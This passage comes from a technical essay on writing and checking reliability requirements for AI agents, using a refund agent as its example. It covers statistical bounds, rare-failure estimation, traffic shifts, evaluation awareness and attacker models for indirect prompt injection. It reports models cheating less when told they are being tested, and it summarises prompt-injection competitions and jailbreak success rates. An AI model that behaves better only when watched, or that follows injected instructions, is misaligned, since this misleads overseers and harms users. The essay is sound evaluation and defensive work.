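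Take a limit b of one failure in 10,000 refund requests. After reviewing the design and the record of earlier versions, an assessor is 90% confident that the agent meets a stricter goal ε of one in 100,000. In the least favourable case, all of that 90% sits exactly at ε, where a good agent has the lowest chance of a clean record. The other 10% sits just above b, where a bad agent has the highest chance of one. After n clean, independent runs, the result is

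```
                      0.9 × (1 − ε)^n
confidence = -----------------------------------
             0.9 × (1 − ε)^n  +  0.1 × (1 − b)^n
```

This reaches 95% after about 8,300 failure-free runs. The zero-failure rule requires 29,956, although its 95% measures something different. The first number is lower because it relies on the assessor's prior confidence that the system meets the goal. An assessor who starts with 50% confidence needs about 32,700 failure-free runs.

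At very low limits, the final confidence comes almost entirely from the opinion held before testing. With a limit of one in a billion, a goal of one in 10 billion and the same 90% starting confidence, a million clean runs raise the confidence to only 90.008%. The sceptics' point still holds, although the calculation shows how much of the claim rests on judgement.

That judgement is easier to defend for some components than for others. Littlewood and Strigini say that careful development is evidence that a program may contain no faults, more than evidence that its failure rate is below some number. An assessor could reasonably say that a short monitor may contain no faults if engineers have proved it correct, but this is hard to believe of a language model. A good record for the previous version of a model may also be weak evidence about a retrained one.

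### When a clean record is bad news

The calculation above also assumed independent tests. *The Unnecessity of Assuming Statistically Independent Tests in Bayesian Software Reliability Assessments* (Salako and Zhao, 2022) examines what happens if the assessor is slightly unsure of this assumption. Its model adds a second unknown, the probability that a test fails if the previous one failed. If this equals the ordinary failure probability, the tests are independent. If it is 1, every test has the same result as the first, so a system with a failure probability of one in 10,000 has a 99.99% chance of passing any number of tests.

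They applied the model to a limit of one failure in 10,000 demands, a figure used in assessing Sizewell B. Three hypothetical assessors began with between 60% and 83% confidence that the system met it. Each allowed a 5% chance that test results were positively correlated and a 5% chance that they were negatively correlated. If the results were assumed to be independent, confidence rose towards certainty as failure-free tests accumulated. In the conservative calculation, it rose at first, reached a peak and then fell towards zero. Allowing for negative correlation made no visible difference, so the allowance for positive correlation caused the whole fall.

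A simplified version for the refund agent shows why. The assessor is again 90% confident that the agent meets the goal of one failure in 100,000. The other 10% is split evenly between a bad agent with a sound test and a bad agent with a test that passes everything, perhaps because the checker is reading the wrong log.

| Clean runs | Confidence if tests are independent | Confidence with the 5% doubt |
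|---|---|---|
| 8,300 | 95.0% | 92.0% |
| 20,000 | 98.2% | 92.8% |
| 100,000 | over 99.99% | 86.9% |
| 300,000 | over 99.99% | 47.3% |
| 1,000,000 | over 99.99% | 0.1% |

An agent that exactly meets the goal should fail about ten times in a million runs. If it never fails, the most likely explanation is that the test cannot detect failures, in which case the assessor has learned nothing about the agent. In *Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests*, Salako and Zhao (2022) find cases in which a record with some failures justifies more confidence than a record with none.

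The fall to zero depends on a prior that rules out a perfect system. In preliminary results from Salako and Zhao, the two calculations come much closer together when the prior gives some probability to fault-free software. For an agent that surely fails sometimes, the practical lesson is to plant known failures in the test and confirm that the checker catches them.

A buyer may care less about the failure rate than about whether the system will go the next year without an unverified refund. In *Conservative Software Reliability Assessments Using Collections of Bayesian Inference Problems*, Salako and Muhammad (2025) give the lowest probability of handling a stated number of future demands without failure that is consistent with the assessor's beliefs and the test record. They again assume independence, and they repeat the warning that small departures from it can matter a great deal.

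### Estimating failures too rare to observe

Researchers on language models have tried to estimate failure rates too low for ordinary sampling to measure by using importance sampling, which makes rare failures more common in testing and then corrects for the change. Suppose one customer in a million uses an odd phrase on which the agent always fails. A tester who puts the phrase into one message in a hundred will see about 100 failures in 10,000 runs. Because the phrase appeared 10,000 times more often than it does in real use, each failure counts as a ten-thousandth of a failure, and the estimated rate is one in a million. The estimate is correct on average, provided that the altered messages include every kind that causes a failure, but if the tester never thinks of the phrase, the estimate is zero.

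*Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models* (Wu and Hilton, 2024) tested the idea on transformers with one, two or four layers. It estimated the probability that a random input would make a chosen token the model's top choice. The true probabilities were between one in 100,000 and one in a billion. Each method could call the model 65,536 times, and the paper checked the estimates against about 4.3 billion random inputs.

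Wu and Hilton compared importance sampling with activation extrapolation, which fits a probability distribution to numbers inside the network and uses its tail to estimate how often rare outputs occur. One version of activation extrapolation splits the internal state for each input into two parts and assumes that the parts are independent. Recombining the parts turns 65,536 real states into as many as 4.3 billion artificial ones. Both approaches beat ordinary sampling, and importance sampling did better overall. But Wu and Hilton had first adjusted each method's raw estimates to fit the known answers, which a company estimating an unknown failure rate could not do.

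In *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation*, Parulekar and Liu (2026) scored the methods without that adjustment. For the rarest tokens, importance sampling often found no triggering input and returned zero, while the recombination method tended to overestimate. Their own method breaks a rare event into stages. A one-in-a-billion event might become nine stages, with one in ten internal states passing each stage. The method assumes that each coordinate of the internal state, after rescaling, follows a bell-shaped curve with heavier tails than the normal distribution. Its estimates were less biased, but some were far too low, which Parulekar and Liu attribute to tails that did not have the assumed shape.

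The ranking of the two methods depended on how heavily the scoring penalised underestimates. The recombination method scored better when the penalty was severe, because it tended to overestimate. A buyer checking a safety limit would prefer overestimates, but neither method guarantees them. The reference values used to check the methods are also imprecise for the rarest events, since a one-in-a-billion event occurs only about four times in 4.3 billion inputs.

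Those experiments varied the input and always took the model's top choice. *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (Angell, Singhal and colleagues, 2026) studies how replies to a fixed request vary. Llama-3.1-8B's most likely reply was harmful for 1.6% of 313 harmful requests. After 10,000 sampled replies to each request, 74% of the requests had produced at least one harmful reply.

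One way to estimate the probability of rare harmful replies from fewer samples is to alter the model's internal activations to make an unsafe version, sample from it, and weight each harmful reply by how much less likely the original model was to write it. The calculation makes no assumption about the shape of the distribution's tail, but the unsafe version must produce the same kinds of harmful reply as the original reasonably often. Otherwise, a small sample will usually give an estimate that is too low. For most requests, estimates from 1,000 weighted samples agreed with those from 10,000 ordinary samples. This comparison checks the method only for probabilities down to about one in 10,000, because 10,000 ordinary samples cannot measure anything much rarer.

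In *Rare Event Analysis of Large Language Models*, Dorman, Gillman and colleagues (2026) apply a method from physics to whole texts. Their program cuts a completed text at some point, has the model write a new ending, and accepts or rejects the result in a way that favours unusual texts. It then corrects for this preference. Again, the method assumes no tail shape, but the program must run long enough to reach all the relevant kinds of text. They demonstrated it on a model with 8 million parameters that writes children's stories, estimating how often it produces text that is very hard to read. Because the model was small, they could generate millions of samples, so the demonstration gives little indication of how much computation the method would need on a commercial agent.

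### Forecasting from the worst queries

In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), most of them at Anthropic, use a small test to forecast rare behaviours in a large deployment. They measure the probability, however small, that each test query elicits the unwanted behaviour, then examine how the highest of these probabilities grows as the number of queries increases.

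The forecast assumes that the extreme values follow a Gumbel distribution, one of the three standard shapes that maximums of large samples tend towards. Under this assumption, the negative logarithm of the highest probability shrinks by a constant factor with each tenfold increase in queries. If the worst of 100 queries elicits the behaviour with probability 10⁻⁸ and the worst of 1,000 with probability 10⁻⁴, the exponent has halved, so the forecast is 10⁻² for the worst of 10,000 queries and 10⁻¹ for the worst of 100,000. In practice, Jones and colleagues fit a line to the ten highest values in the test, which makes the forecast sensitive to which queries happened to be sampled.

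The forecasting method was tested on queries that Claude had written to elicit dangerous chemical and biological information. It used 100 to 1,000 queries to forecast the result for the worst query among 10,000 to 90,000. The forecast was within a factor of ten of the true value 72% of the time and too low 34% of the time. The average error was a factor of about 50, presumably because a minority of forecasts missed by far more than the rest. A simpler method that fitted a curve to all the queries was too low 72% of the time.

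These forecasts would be useful as a warning before a release, but they cannot yet serve as a pass-or-fail test. Jones and colleagues leave the margin of uncertainty to later work, so a contract would have no confidence level to cite. The simulated deployments were at most 1,000 times larger than the tests. Their queries also came from the same source as the test queries, whereas real users may change what they ask and attackers certainly will.

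### Comparing forecasts with later counts

Butler and Finelli warned that a statistical model can be accurate for moderately reliable systems but wrong for extremely reliable ones, and that no feasible experiment would reveal the difference. That was a fair description for flight computers. But a language model that answers a billion queries a day will produce a one-in-a-billion failure about once a day, so its vendor can learn within weeks whether a forecast of that failure rate was right.

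The vendor would have to publish the forecast before release, with a range, the version of the model and the period it covers. If the forecast is 0.3 to 3 unverified refunds per million requests, 100 million requests should produce roughly 30 to 300. A count of 2,000 would refute it. One accurate forecast could be luck, so the vendor would need to forecast many kinds of failure. If the vendor gives 90% ranges for 50 of them, about 45 of the ranges should contain the later count. That record would give buyers a reason to trust the method's forecast for the next version, though a retrained model might have a different pattern of rare failures.

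Sceptics could reasonably reject a comparison that relied on an unreliable checker. If a classifier wrongly flags one harmless reply in 10,000, a billion replies produce 100,000 false alarms, and a handful of real failures would be very hard to find among them. The first comparisons should therefore use failures that a program can recognise in a log. The refund rule is a good candidate because a monitor can block every unverified refund and still record the attempt. The company then loses no money while it counts how often the agent tries to break the rule.

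## Which inputs the probability is taken over

A failure rate describes a system and a set of inputs together. If a tester draws 300 refund requests at random from last quarter's conversations and sees no failures, the result supports a limit of 1% for last quarter's requests, but the company wants to know about next quarter's. Supporters of sampling see this as a practical problem and argue that a recent log is a good substitute for the near future, because customers ask for refunds in much the same way from one quarter to the next. Critics reply that this doesn't work for systems that accept any text. They argue that people keep finding new uses for a general assistant, so nobody can describe the population of future inputs that a failure rate needs to have any meaning.

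The critics' argument is much stronger for a general assistant than for a refund service, where the company decides what the agent may handle. Engineers in two older fields also had to describe in advance how a system would be used, and their methods apply to agents.

### Operational profiles and design domains

Software reliability engineers use an operational profile, which lists what users will do with a program and gives each activity a probability. A profile for a cash machine might be 70% withdrawals, 25% balance checks and 5% transfers. *Reliability Assessment and Safety Arguments for Machine Learning Components in System Assurance* (Dong, Huang and colleagues, 2021) calls reliability a user-centred property because it depends on how people behave. For example, a cash machine that often fails on transfers can still be reliable for customers who only withdraw cash.

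Engineers of automated vehicles use an operational design domain, the set of conditions in which a vehicle is meant to drive itself, such as mapped city streets in daylight without snow. The domain does not assign probabilities to the conditions within it.

Road tests show why it matters which inputs a probability covers. *Assessing the Safety and Reliability of Autonomous Vehicles from Road Testing* (Zhao, Robu and colleagues, 2019) cites a calculation by the RAND Corporation, a research institute, that self-driving cars would need to drive 275 million miles without a death to show at 95% confidence that they are as safe as human drivers. The calculation assumes that every mile carries the same risk, independently of the others. A company that drove all those miles on dry highways would still know little about how safe its cars are on snowy city streets.

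A requirement for the refund agent needs both a domain and a profile. The original table had a single line for the input distribution, and a fuller version might look like this:

| Part | Entry for the refund agent |
|---|---|
| Domain | Refund requests by web chat, in English or Spanish, for orders up to $500 |
| Outside the domain | The agent passes the customer to a person; a separate requirement limits how often it fails to |
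| Source | All such requests received from 1 July to 30 September |
| Sampling | Independent random draws, with every request equally likely |
| Starting state | The opening message, with the order records as they stood at that moment |
| Later messages | A named version of a customer simulator, given the facts of the original case |
| Tools | The identity tool times out as often as it did in the log |

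Some of these entries can affect the result in ways that are easy to miss. If the tester drew customers instead of requests, someone who asks for a refund every week would count no more than someone who asks once a year. The log may also have gaps. If a company removes conversations with attachments for technical reasons, the test won't cover requests that include a photograph of a broken kettle.

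### The same failure rates under two traffic mixes

The overall failure rate is the sum, over all categories of request, of each category's share multiplied by its failure rate. A change in the shares is therefore enough to turn a compliant agent into a non-compliant one. In this illustration, the agent itself stays the same:

| Category | Failure rate | Share, July–September | Share, January |
|---|---|---|---|
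| Customer signed in to an account | 0.2% | 80% | 55% |
| Customer without an account | 1% | 15% | 20% |
| Recipient returning a gift | 6% | 5% | 25% |
| **Overall failure rate** | | **0.61%** | **1.81%** |

With a limit of 1%, the agent passes on the autumn log but fails after Christmas. A tester who knows the rate for each category can calculate the overall rate for any mix, so it makes sense to test each category separately and sample extra gift returns, which are rare in the log but cause about half the failures. The company could also require a rate of at most 1% in every category, which would protect it against any mix of the three, but this agent would not meet that requirement.

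Real traffic can shift just as sharply. Anthropic's *Preparing for the 2026 US midterms* (2026) reports that about 0.51% of US conversations on Claude.ai in a one-week sample were about elections or voting. On Election Day the share was more than 5%, according to Anthropic's *Looking back on the 2026 midterms* (2026). If an assistant made a mistake in a third of election conversations and in 1% of all others, its overall failure rate would have risen from about 1.2% to 2.6% in a few weeks without any change to the model.

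Reweighting corrects only for changes in each category's share of the inputs. If a product recall brings in gift recipients with a kind of complaint that isn't in the log, the 6% in the table no longer applies to them.

### From small cells to replayed conversations

Dong and colleagues apply the same sum to much smaller categories. Their method, which builds on an earlier model from the same group, estimates the probability that an image classifier mislabels a random input. It divides the space of possible inputs into small cells, each small enough that every input in it should have the same label. Data from operation gives the probability that an input falls into each cell. The tester then estimates what share of each cell the classifier gets wrong, multiplies this share by the cell's probability, and adds up the results:

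```
P(misclassification) = Σ (probability of cell) × (share of cell misclassified)
```

If three cells have probabilities of 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1, and the classifier gets 0%, 1% and 5% of the inputs in them wrong, the overall error rate is 0.7%. The method uses robustness tests, which look for small changes to an input that change its classification. Such tests usually establish only whether such a change exists. Here, the tester measures how common these changes are and gives more weight to the places where real inputs fall.

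Dong and colleagues tried the method on simulated underwater vehicles and a physical ground vehicle. The method is hard to apply to customers' messages because its cells depend on nearby inputs having the same correct answer. "I have proved my identity" and "I haven't proved my identity" differ by a few letters but need different responses.

More recent work on language models uses recorded inputs instead of a mathematical description of them. In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026) draw random points from ChatGPT conversations with an earlier model. They keep each conversation up to the user's message and have the new model write the next reply. A grading model then checks the reply for each kind of misbehaviour. Nobody has to list categories of input or estimate their shares, because a random sample of conversations contains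 them in the right proportions. But the method tests one reply at a time, so it misses how customers react to what the agent writes.

### Models that recognise a test

A test can use the right mix of requests and still give the wrong failure rate if the model behaves differently when it recognises the test. The highlights of OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) report that GPT-6.2 Astra showed more signs of this evaluation awareness than GPT-6 Astra. Mowshowitz (2026) quotes the finding in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* and comments that the earlier model was already highly aware. Two months before the GPT-6.2 card was published, in September, OpenAI added a caution to its *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) that observing no failures does not establish reliability across settings.

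A model's awareness that it is being evaluated matters for a requirement only if it changes what the model does. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026, on the forum LessWrong) criticises Anthropic for leaving out this effect. Anthropic reported that evaluation awareness shaped a concrete choice in 43% of its audit transcripts for Claude Mythos 5.2, compared with 32% to 36% for three earlier models, but gave little indication of whether those choices made the model look better or worse than it would in use.

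A small experiment, also on LessWrong, suggests that the effect can be large. In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (2026), peralice gave Claude models a task that offered an easy way to cheat, with and without an opening line saying the task was part of a benchmark of agent behaviour. The line reduced Fable 5.2's cheating rate from 34% to 7%, but Fable 5.1's only from 57% to 53%. Under a requirement of at most 10%, Fable 5.2 would pass with the line and fail badly without it. The result comes from one artificial task and a few days' work, and peralice calls it very tentative.

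Replaying real conversations removes many of the clues that a model is being tested. Williams and colleagues asked GPT-5.2 to judge whether records of its own runs came from tests or real use. It classified at least 98.9% of the runs from conventional tests as tests, compared with 5.38% of real conversations. The rate for replayed conversations was within a factor of 2.6 of the rate for real ones. GPT-5.2 is older than the models above, which may detect clues that it missed.

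Tests can also differ from real use when they rely on imitation tools. *Screen Before You Serve* (2026) describes how the bank Nubank tests customer-service agents on simulated conversations before release. Its engineers can run 100 conversations in under ten minutes, and the tests have caught failed tool calls and a faulty server configuration. In these tests, tools that would change a customer's records return invented responses in the right format, so the real database, its delays and any side effects go untested. This gap could be critical for the refund agent, because if the imitation identity tool always responds at once, the test can't show whether the agent skips the identity check when the real tool times out.

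Better imitations are possible. Williams and colleagues had one language model imitate the tools in coding tasks and another try to pick the real run from a pair. Without extra help, the imitation passed as real 11.6% of the time. This rose to 49.5%, close to the 50% expected from guessing, when the imitating model could consult the original run, a copy of the code, earlier tool responses and read-only network services.

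### A dispute about voting answers

Before the 2026 US midterm elections, the nonprofit Innovating for the Public Good commissioned a test of seven chatbots and search tools on questions that voters ask. The testers had collected 151,872 answers by late October (Gardner, 2026, *New Analysis Finds AI Platforms Providing Voters With Inaccurate, Outdated Election Information*). In October's data, about 14% of answers about voting logistics were wrong or outdated (McQue, 2026, *AI chatbots are becoming political advisers. Their answers can mislead voters*, NPR). The rate was one in three for Claude, one in four for Microsoft's Copilot and one in ten for ChatGPT.

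Anthropic objected that some of Claude's safeguards may have been inactive because part of the test used its developer interface. The nonprofit replied that it had found comparable results on the web version. For the purposes of a requirement, the developer interface and the web version are two systems, since a chat application may add instructions, search tools and filters that a developer's program does not receive. The nonprofit's reply counts against Anthropic's explanation, but asking the same questions through both interfaces on the same days would give the clearest answer. Asking 500 questions on each would very probably reveal a difference of ten percentage points.

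The 14% also depends on the mix of chatbots and languages tested. Bot Mutiny's *AI Chatbots Gave Wrong Voting Info and Candidate Lists Before Midterms* (2026) reports that accuracy depended more on the chatbot than on the question. The figure averages the answers the testers collected, but voters don't divide their questions among chatbots in the same proportions. If nearly all voters used ChatGPT, the rate they experienced would be closer to one in ten. Gardner also reports large differences between answers in English and Spanish.

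### Requirements with an expiry date

The inputs and the system both change, so a verdict should not last indefinitely. The company can state in the requirement when the supplier has to test again.

The first trigger is any change to the version or configuration that the requirement names. Zhao and colleagues note that redesigning a car after a fatal accident could make the earlier test data obsolete. Discarding all earlier results after every small update is expensive, so they also studied how often human drivers took over from Waymo's self-driving cars over 51 months. They fitted several models of how this rate changes, checked each model's past forecasts, and corrected the forecasts for past errors. Such forecasts help with planning tests, but they do not verify the new version.

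A second trigger is drift in the mix of requests. One simple measure takes the change in each category's share, ignores the signs, adds the changes up and halves the total. In the refund table, the changes are 25, 5 and 20 percentage points, so the mix has drifted by 25 points. If the rates within categories stay the same, the overall failure rate can change by no more than

```
drift × (highest category rate − lowest category rate)
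```

which is 0.25 × 5.8, or 1.45 percentage points. The actual change was 1.2. The autumn total of 0.61% leaves room for an increase of 0.39 points before the agent reaches its 1% limit, so a drift limit of 6 points would keep it compliant. The company would have noticed the January gift returns long before the mix had shifted by 25 points.

This calculation uses estimated rates and doesn't account for changes within a category. The third safeguard is therefore to keep testing on live traffic, but this reintroduces the problem of stopping when the results look good. If a manager keeps checking ordinary 95% Clopper-Pearson limits every morning, the upper limit will eventually fall below the true failure rate.

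### A bound that allows any number of looks

In 1970 the statistician Herbert Robbins published an anytime-valid bound, the kind that allows for repeated looks. Suppose the agent has failed in x of its first n runs. For each candidate failure rate q, the tester calculates the probability of exactly x failures in n runs and keeps q in the interval as long as

```
(n + 1) × C(n, x) × q^x × (1 − q)^(n − x)  >  α
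```

Here C(n, x) is the number of ways to choose which x of the n runs fail, and α is the allowed error, such as 0.05. The limits are the lowest and highest rates still in the interval.

The formula comes from comparing two explanations of the results. One is that the failure rate is q. The other gives equal weight to every rate p from 0 to 1. The ratio of the probabilities that they assign to the observed sequence is

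```
         average over all p of  p^x × (1 − p)^(n − x)                1
ratio =  --------------------------------------------  =  ------------------------------------------
                   q^x × (1 − q)^(n − x)                  (n + 1) × C(n, x) × q^x × (1 − q)^(n − x)
```

If q is the true rate, this ratio behaves like the money of a gambler who starts with $1 and plays a fair game. After one run, the ratio is 0.5/q if the agent failed and 0.5/(1 − q) if it succeeded. These outcomes have probabilities q and 1 − q, so the ratio's expected value is 1. At every later run, the expected next value likewise equals the current one. A gambler in a fair game who cannot go into debt has at most a one-in-twenty chance of ever turning $1 into $20, since otherwise stopping at $20 would make a profit on average. With α = 0.05, the tester rejects a rate only when its ratio reaches 20, and so has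 at most a 5% chance of ever rejecting the true rate, even if the tester checks after every run.

This method needs more runs than a test of fixed length. With no failures, the upper limit reaches 1% after 984 runs, compared with 299 for the fixed test. An agent that fails in 30 of 6,000 runs has an upper limit of about 0.99%, while a fixed test could have accepted the same failure rate after 1,200 runs, with 6 failures. At a thousand requests a day, the extra 4,800 runs take less than five days. The company can reduce the number of runs by averaging only over the failure rates it expects. If it averages over rates from 0 to 2%, 534 runs without a failure are enough, but it has to choose the range before it sees any results.

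The lower limit is just as useful. Once it rises above 1%, the live traffic shows that the agent breaks the requirement. With the January mix, an agent handling a thousand requests a day would typically reach this point after three or four days.

That is true only if the count starts in January. Robbins's bound assumes independent runs and a constant failure rate, and a long good record can hide a recent change. If the count also included 90,000 autumn requests with a failure rate of 0.61%, the combined rate would stay below 1% for the first 43 days of January's traffic. The company should restart the count at fixed intervals and divide the allowed error among the restarts. With twelve monthly counts, each would need 1,256 clean runs instead of 984, a number this company would reach on the second day.

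### Measuring the same requirement before release and in use

The dispute over populations depends on how much failure rates change between a test and later use, which neither side can settle by argument. Williams and colleagues have measured this change for ChatGPT, using about 1.3 million conversations from four releases. For GPT-5.4, they finalised their forecasts for 20 kinds of misbehaviour before looking at the results from real use, although they had updated the method after the release. They used the same graders for the forecasts and the results.

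For misbehaviours whose rate changed by at least half, the forecasts got the direction right 84% of the time, and most forecast rates were within a factor of two to five of the real ones. But for GPT-5.4 they were no better overall than assuming that nothing would change from the previous model. The worst forecast was for a model using its web browser as a calculator while pretending to search. The forecast rate was 1.7 cases per 100,000 replies, and the real rate was 35.2. A supplier with a limit of 10 per 100,000 would have passed on the forecast before release and failed on the real rate afterwards.

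Williams and colleagues had GPT-5.4 reply, in the same test system, to old conversations and to conversations from its own period of use. If the test system had matched real use perfectly, using old conversations would have caused errors of at most a factor of about 2.5. Most of the large errors came from differences between the test system and the real one. Their cause matters more to the dispute than their size, and it favours the supporters of sampling, since old inputs were a tolerable guide to later ones.

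This evidence covers one company's ordinary chat traffic, without business customers, file attachments or coding agents. Misbehaviour rates often varied more within one model's lifetime than between successive models, although changes to the model's instructions may explain some of that variation. The population is a bigger problem for outsiders without access to private logs. With WildChat, a public collection of conversations from 2023 and 2024, the average error rose from a factor of 1.75 to 2.44. OpenAI has since used the method on its own employees' coding tasks, and its card for GPT-6 Astra includes those forecasts.

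The refund company could run the same comparison with three measurements, all using the same checker. The rates here are illustrative.

| Measurement | Failure rate |
|---|---|
| Test system, last quarter's requests | 0.6% |
| Test system, this quarter's requests | 0.7% |
| Live system, this quarter's requests | 1.9% |

The small gap between the first two rows means the population has hardly changed. The large gap between the last two rows suggests that the test system is the cause, perhaps because it uses an imitation identity tool that never times out. If the first gap were large instead, the critics would be right about this agent, and the company would have to narrow the domain or test more often.

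Answering the question for general assistants would take the same three measurements over many releases and kinds of use, not just a few such tables for refund agents. The measurements would have to include the months after a vendor adds a new tool, when old conversations are least likely to resemble new ones. If the first gap usually stayed within a factor of two even in those months, a supplier could meet a 1% requirement by demonstrating 0.5% on recent logs. If the gap often reached a factor of ten, a percentage for a general assistant would apply only to the period in which it was measured.

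## Requirements that must hold against an attacker

The blind-spot agent described earlier meets a 1% limit on its average failure rate, but a thief who finds a message in its blind spot can make the agent fail every time by resending it. Security engineers conclude that an average failure rate is a poor measure of protection against someone searching for the worst input. Their opponents reply that the obvious alternative, a requirement that holds for every possible input, can rarely be proved for a system that accepts any text.

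Nasr, Carlini and colleagues note in *The Attacker Moves Second* (2025) that cryptographers' formal definitions of security usually cover all attackers who satisfy a stated assumption, such as a limit on computing power. A requirement for an agent can likewise state what the attacker knows and can do, and then cover any attack such an attacker could find.

### Choices that belong to an opponent

In the Markov chains of earlier sections, every move has a probability. A Markov decision process also has states where someone chooses one of several actions, and the chosen action determines the probabilities of the next move. Kwiatkowska and Parker, in *Advances in Probabilistic Model Checking*, explain that modellers use such choices where they don't know the probabilities, for instance because the environment is unknown. For the refund agent, the attacker chooses which messages to send, and the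 agent responds randomly.

A strategy is a rule for picking the next action from the history so far. Kwiatkowska and Parker call it an adversary, even when it doesn't represent anyone hostile. A PCTL requirement is true of a Markov decision process only if it holds for every strategy. To check an upper limit on the failure probability, a program therefore calculates the highest probability possible under any strategy.

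Suppose an attacker can send either a short message or a long one, with these illustrative results:

| Message | Unverified refund | Conversation ends | Agent asks another question |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short | 1% | 99% | – |
| Long | 0.5% | 9.5% | 90% |

After a question, the attacker faces the same choice again. A long message is half as likely as a short one to produce a refund immediately, but it usually keeps the conversation going. If x is the attacker's best chance of ever getting the refund, then

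```
x = max(0.01, 0.005 + 0.90x)
```

The solution is 0.05, which the attacker achieves by always sending long messages. If ordinary customers send only short messages, the agent meets `P≤0.01 [not verified U refund]` for them, but this attacker raises the probability to five times the limit. In larger models, a program can find the maximum by starting with x = 0 and repeatedly substituting the result into the right-hand side. Here that gives 0.01, 0.014, 0.0176 and so on, approaching 0.05.

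To estimate this number by sampling, a tester has to choose which message to send at each step. Choosing by coin toss gives a failure rate of about 1.4%, and more runs won't correct it, because they measure only that strategy. Once the tester fixes a strategy, the process becomes a Markov chain and the earlier statistical tests apply. The probabilistic contracts described earlier need similar care, since they assume that an attacker's wording cannot change a tool's failure rate.

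Statistical model checking for decision processes adds a search over strategies. The method in *Smart Sampling for Lightweight Verification of Markov Decision Processes* (2014) tries many randomly chosen strategies on a few runs each, then uses the remaining runs on the most promising. The best strategy found gives only a lower bound on how well an opponent can do. *PAC Statistical Model Checking for Markov Decision Processes and Stochastic Games* (2019) gives both upper and lower bounds at a stated confidence (PAC stands for "probably approximately correct"). Its method requires a finite set of states and a known minimum for the transition probabilities, and nobody has either for an agent that reads free text.

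For such an agent, a strategy is a way of writing messages, and most randomly chosen strategies would be useless. Companies therefore hire people, or use other models, to search for effective ones, a practice they call red-teaming. A red team's best result is also only a lower limit on what an attacker can achieve.

### Describing the attacker

An attacker model has six parts: the attacker's goal, knowledge, access, number of attempts, ability to adapt, and budget. Two recent papers state nearly all of them. Both study indirect prompt injection, in which the attacker hides instructions in an email, web page or other text that an agent reads while working for somebody else. *AutoDojo* (Ma, Li and colleagues, 2026) uses a language model to write and revise the hidden instructions automatically. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026)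 reports on a public competition. The last column of the table below describes an attacker for the refund rule.

| Part | AutoDojo | Competition | Refund rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Goal | An action that the user did not request | A specified harmful action, concealed from the user | A refund on another person's order |
| Knowledge | General kinds of defence, but not which one is in use | The conversation so far and the exact target action | The account holder's name and order number |
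| Access | Text in at least one place that the agent reads | Part of one document, web page or tool result | The web chat |
| Attempts | Six rounds of revision for each target | 271,588 in total, by 464 people | 100 conversations |
| Adaptation | After each round, from a count of successes | Between attempts | After every reply |
| Budget | Paid use of a leading language model | Participants' time, for $40,000 in prizes | $500 and one week |

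The attacker's access to the model makes a particularly large difference. Nasr and colleagues distinguish attackers who can inspect the model's internals, those who see the probabilities of its outputs, and those who see only the text. A company that uses a vendor's model might reasonably specify an attacker who sees only the text. But if the model's weights are public, an attacker can download them and prepare the attack on a private copy.

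With these entries, the refund rule might read, "Version 4.2 of the agent shall issue an unverified refund in at most 5% of campaigns. A campaign is up to 100 web-chat conversations within one week by a person who knows the account holder's name and order number. That person may revise messages after every reply and may spend up to $500. The supplier shall demonstrate this limit at 95% confidence, using testers the buyer appoints."

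Each trial is now a whole campaign. By the zero-failure rule, the supplier needs 59 independent campaigns without an unverified refund, which means up to 5,900 conversations and $29,500 in attackers' budgets. If every conversation carried the same independent risk, meeting the campaign limit would require keeping that risk to about 0.05% or less, a twentieth of the limit for ordinary customers.

The 59 campaigns still measure an average, now across testers, who differ greatly in skill. In the competition, a few participants produced a disproportionate share of the successes. Dziemian and colleagues found five groups of attacks that worked in several scenarios with minimal changes, and four of those groups each had a single author. The buyer should therefore specify who the testers are, and could treat a team that shares its discoveries as one attacker.

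### What repeated attempts add

If each attempt succeeds independently with probability p, the chance of at least one success in K attempts is 1 − (1 − p)^K. A 0.1% chance per attempt becomes 63% over 1,000 attempts. *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks* (Nguyen, Menon and colleagues, 2026) cautions that the formula may not hold when attackers adapt or requests differ in difficulty. Adaptation tends to raise the chance of success above the formula's result, while variation in difficulty tends to lower it.

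When some tasks are harder to attack than others, repeated attempts on the same task succeed less often than the formula predicts. The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals* reports that strong attacks on Claude Opus 4.5 succeeded 4.7% of the time on one attempt, 33.6% within ten and 63% within a hundred. Starting from 4.7%, the formula predicts 38% within ten and 99% within a hundred. The reported rates are probably lower because some tasks were much harder to attack than others.

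A low average failure rate gives the buyer less assurance against an attacker than it might seem to. Suppose the average is 0.1% because one task in a hundred fails on 10% of attempts and the other 99 never fail. An attacker who picks a task at random and tries it a thousand times has only about a 1% chance of causing a failure. An attacker who knows which task is weak will need about ten attempts on average.

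Researchers also disagree about how to predict an attacker's success over many attempts from a smaller test. *Statistical Estimation of Adversarial Risk in Large Language Models under Best-of-N Sampling* (2026) assumes that success probabilities across requests follow a beta distribution. *Escaping Alignment* (2026) uses a log-normal distribution instead and disputes the clean power law that earlier work reported. A contract should therefore require testing with the full number of attempts it names, if the parties can afford it.

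If the attacker adapts, the formula underestimates the probability of a successful attack. For example, if the attacker's chance starts at 0.1% and rises by 0.1 percentage points after every 100 attempts, the probability of success within 1,000 attempts is 99.6%, compared with 63% if the chance stays at 0.1%. An attack that has worked once is also likely to work again. In the competition, Anthropic's Claude models resisted at least 98% of attempts, but when Dziemian and colleagues repeated the attacks that had beaten each model, at least half succeeded again.

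Attackers can also develop an attack on one model and use it on another. Attacks that had worked on Claude Opus 4.5, the most robust model in the competition, succeeded 44% to 81% of the time on the other models.

Across all participants in the competition, successes grew roughly in proportion to attempts, so the overall success rate didn't rise steadily. Individuals may still have improved, since people joined at different times and switched between models and scenarios. For two models, successes rose sharply when someone discovered a widely reusable attack.

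### Three forms of robustness claim

A supplier can make a claim about attacks in three forms. For the refund rule, they might be worded like this:

| Form | Example |
|---|---|
| Success rate against a fixed set of attacks | At most 0.5% of the 2,000 attacks in a named set lead to an unverified refund |
| Cost or time to first success | A named team of experienced testers needs at least 200 hours on average to obtain one |
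| Certificate for a defined set | No message of any kind leads to one, provided that the identity tool works correctly |

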